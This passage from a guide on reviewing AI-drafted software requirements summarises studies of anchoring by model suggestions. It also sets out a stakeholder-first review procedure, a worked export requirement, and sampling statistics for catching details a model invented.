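Reviewers, like stakeholders, can be influenced. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, August 2026) reports an experiment with 34 bachelor's students at the University of Florence. The students inspected the requirements for two video games, one in each of two sessions a week apart. Half used ChatGPT only in the first session, and the other half only in the second. The two documents contained 79 requirements, 40 of which had one of nine kinds of smell, such as a vague pronoun or a contradiction with another requirement.

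When the students used ChatGPT, their F1 scores for finding smells were about 8% lower on average, and they saved no time. They judged the seriousness of the smells they found equally well with or without it. Students who started without ChatGPT improved by about 12% between sessions, compared with 6% or 7% for those who started with it. Broccia and colleagues suspect that students let the model do part of the reading.

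This is modest evidence. The uncertainty ranges for the two F1 averages overlap, and the May 2025 experiment used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now old. The participants were novices, so experienced analysts might do better. The task also differed from a grounding check. A student could find a vague pronoun by reading one requirement closely, whereas a reviewer who checks "within 5 seconds" has to compare the requirement with an answer log. A model that places the right answer beside each element might help with that comparison.

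Broccia and colleagues suggest that people inspect the requirements themselves before using the model. This takes little effort for a few important requirements, but for two hundred it would cancel most of the benefit of a checker. A team with that many could instead have reviewers read a small share of the rewrites without seeing any flags, and use the checker's results for the rest.

Abbasi and colleagues took a different approach with a prototype that makes the review visible. A user enters a story, and up to four models write acceptance criteria, which appear side by side. The reviewer selects criteria from any model, edits the text or requests new versions, and submits a final set. The prototype records the models' outputs, the settings, the selections, the edits and the final submission.

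For the export function, such a log would let a later reader find out which model wrote "within 5 seconds" and whether the reviewer changed it, if that phrase was in the submitted set. But Abbasi and colleagues warn that a final submission doesn't show that the criteria are correct or that all the relevant stakeholders agree. They also warn that the examples the prototype retrieves don't prove a criterion correct. In the paper's illustration, the final set contains two very similar criteria about updating an account balance, each from a different model.

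Agreement between the four models wouldn't support the 5-second limit, since they may all fill in the same common value. Abbasi and colleagues think disagreement between models may be a useful sign that a criterion needs closer inspection, and they plan to study this. They haven't yet evaluated whether the prototype makes criteria more accurate.

### A review procedure

The following procedure puts the stakeholder's answer before the model's:

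1. Rank the flagged elements by the damage they could do, and delete those that only make a design choice.
2. For each remaining element, find the person entitled to decide.
3. Ask that person for the value or rule without showing what the model wrote.
4. Record the reply before going on.
5. If the model's version might still add something useful, show it now, alone and in its full sentence.
6. Record the decision, including who proposed the detail.

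Steps 3 and 4 follow from an experiment on human oversight by Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In it, 150 people judged three simulated criminal cases with advice from a supposed AI, and the advice was wrong in the last case. Among people who gave their own judgment before seeing the advice, 66.2% judged that case correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first.

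The benefit didn't last. After the people who had judged first saw the wrong advice, only 43.2% gave the right final verdict. This was not significantly better than the other group, in which 34.2% were right when they confirmed or changed the advice. An analyst who asks Dana first but records only what Dana says after seeing "5 seconds" may therefore lose most of the benefit.

Asking first is a disadvantage when the advice is good. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63.2% of the people who saw its advice first judged both correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged alone. For facts that a model can look up, such as the formats Excel opens, it may be better to show the information at once. The participants were laypeople judging strangers, while Dana would be describing familiar work and might be harder to sway.

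Showing additions one at a time, as in step 5, has weaker support. *AnchoredAI* (2025) compared ways of giving writers AI feedback and found that they felt more in control when each comment was attached to a particular passage. One writer said that because the suggestions came gradually, "it felt like I had to actually think about changes". These findings don't show that writers caught more errors. Still, an addition shown alone is harder to overlook than one of nine in a fluent sentence.

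Stakeholders' time limits how many elements can go through all six steps. At two minutes per question, Dana could settle 15 in half an hour. The analyst can take the rest to other people, such as a security officer for logging or the lead developer for the file format, which Lee left open. If two people claim the same decision and disagree, the analyst should take the question to someone with authority over both rather than pick an answer.

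### The finished export requirement

Asked in Question 4 what happens if an export takes a minute, Dana replies, "They'd start something else and lose track. 30 seconds is enough." (The reply about the bank's deadline was only an illustration.) The minute in the question may have influenced Dana's figure, so the analyst also asks about an overnight export, which Dana says would be useless at month end.

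Lee also says that finance staff may export reports at any time, and that "at month end" only described when they usually do it. The analyst then explains the difference between "should" and "shall" and shows Lee the model's "shall". Lee confirms that the function is mandatory. The security officer finds no policy that requires a log of exports.

The agreed text is:

> The system shall let only finance staff export reports, within 30 seconds, to a file that opens in Microsoft Excel.

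| Element in the model's rewrite | Decided by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| finance staff | Lee | Kept, with "only" restored |
| export of reports | Original requirement | Kept |
| shall | Lee | Confirmed, with a note that the model proposed it |
| monthly | Lee | Deleted, because exports may happen at any time |
| CSV | Lee | Replaced with "a file that opens in Microsoft Excel" |
| authenticated | Designer | Deleted and left to the design |
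| within 5 seconds | Dana | Replaced with "within 30 seconds" |
| for up to 10,000 rows | Nobody | Deleted, because no source limits the size |
| log each export | Security officer | Deleted, because no policy requires it |

The 30-second limit counts as supported, not confirmed, because Dana gave the figure without seeing the model's. "Shall" is the only confirmed element.

The text combines three things that a tester would check separately, so a strict assessor would split it into three requirements. It also sets the same limit for a report of any size. In the hypothetical project, a plain export of 10,000 rows takes 40 seconds, which is 10 seconds over the limit. The designer can ask Dana whether 40 seconds is acceptable or look for a small speed improvement, and either would take less work than preparing files every hour.

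### Conditions for release

Before handing a set of requirements to designers or an AI agent, a team can apply three conditions:

1. No unsupported element of high consequence remains.
2. Every placeholder and labeled assumption has an owner and a due date.
3. A person has compared a random sample of the remaining elements with their sources and found no unsupported ones.

Checking a sample can't establish the first condition, because a single invented permission or logging rule could do serious harm. Someone has to read every element that affects safety, privacy or a contract, or that would be hard to reverse, including those the automatic checker cleared. This task needs to be assigned to a named person, because many practitioners don't read specifications in full.

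The second condition resembles a criterion in NASA's *NPR 7123.1D*, the agency's rules for systems engineering. To pass the preliminary design review, a project must clearly identify its undecided values and have an acceptable plan and schedule for settling them. A project can therefore release requirements for early design while some points are still open.

The third condition is necessary because checkers miss some inventions, but even a clean sample doesn't rule out inventions elsewhere. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 randomly chosen elements and finds nothing wrong. If the true share of unsupported elements is *p*, the probability of that result is (1 − *p*)^100, which falls to 5% when *p* is 2.95%. At 95% confidence, the true rate could therefore be as high as about 3%. At that rate, two hundred requirements like the export rewrite, with 1,800 elements in total, would contain about 53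 inventions.

A convenient approximation for samples of more than about 30 is 3 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of elements checked.

| Elements checked, none unsupported | Highest plausible rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If the reviewer finds one unsupported element in 100, the limit rises to about 4.7%. The team should then look for similar invented details elsewhere, because a model that added one row limit has probably added others.

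These calculations assume that the reviewer recognizes every invention in the sample. If a reviewer notices only 70% of inventions, a clean sample of 100 is compatible with a rate of about 4.2%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, similarly advises readers of drug trials that report no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied. The sample must also be random, because a reviewer who picks the first 100 elements may miss problems that the model introduced only later in a long document.

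The results apply only to the text that people checked. If someone later asks a model to make the export requirement easier to test, and the new version adds "for reports of up to 10,000 rows" or drops "only", approval of the old sentence does not cover the new one. Abu Nassar and Farchi found that an AI sometimes omitted parts of their specification once it grew beyond a few pages, so even a request for a small change can damage text elsewhere.

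Every further rewrite therefore needs a new check. The reviewer can start quickly by comparing the new version with the approved one, because each element of the approved text already has a source or a recorded decision. The reviewer can concentrate on what the model added, removed or reworded, and then reread each changed requirement in full.

Changing the model also calls for a new sample, even if the prompt stays the same, because the new model may add different details.
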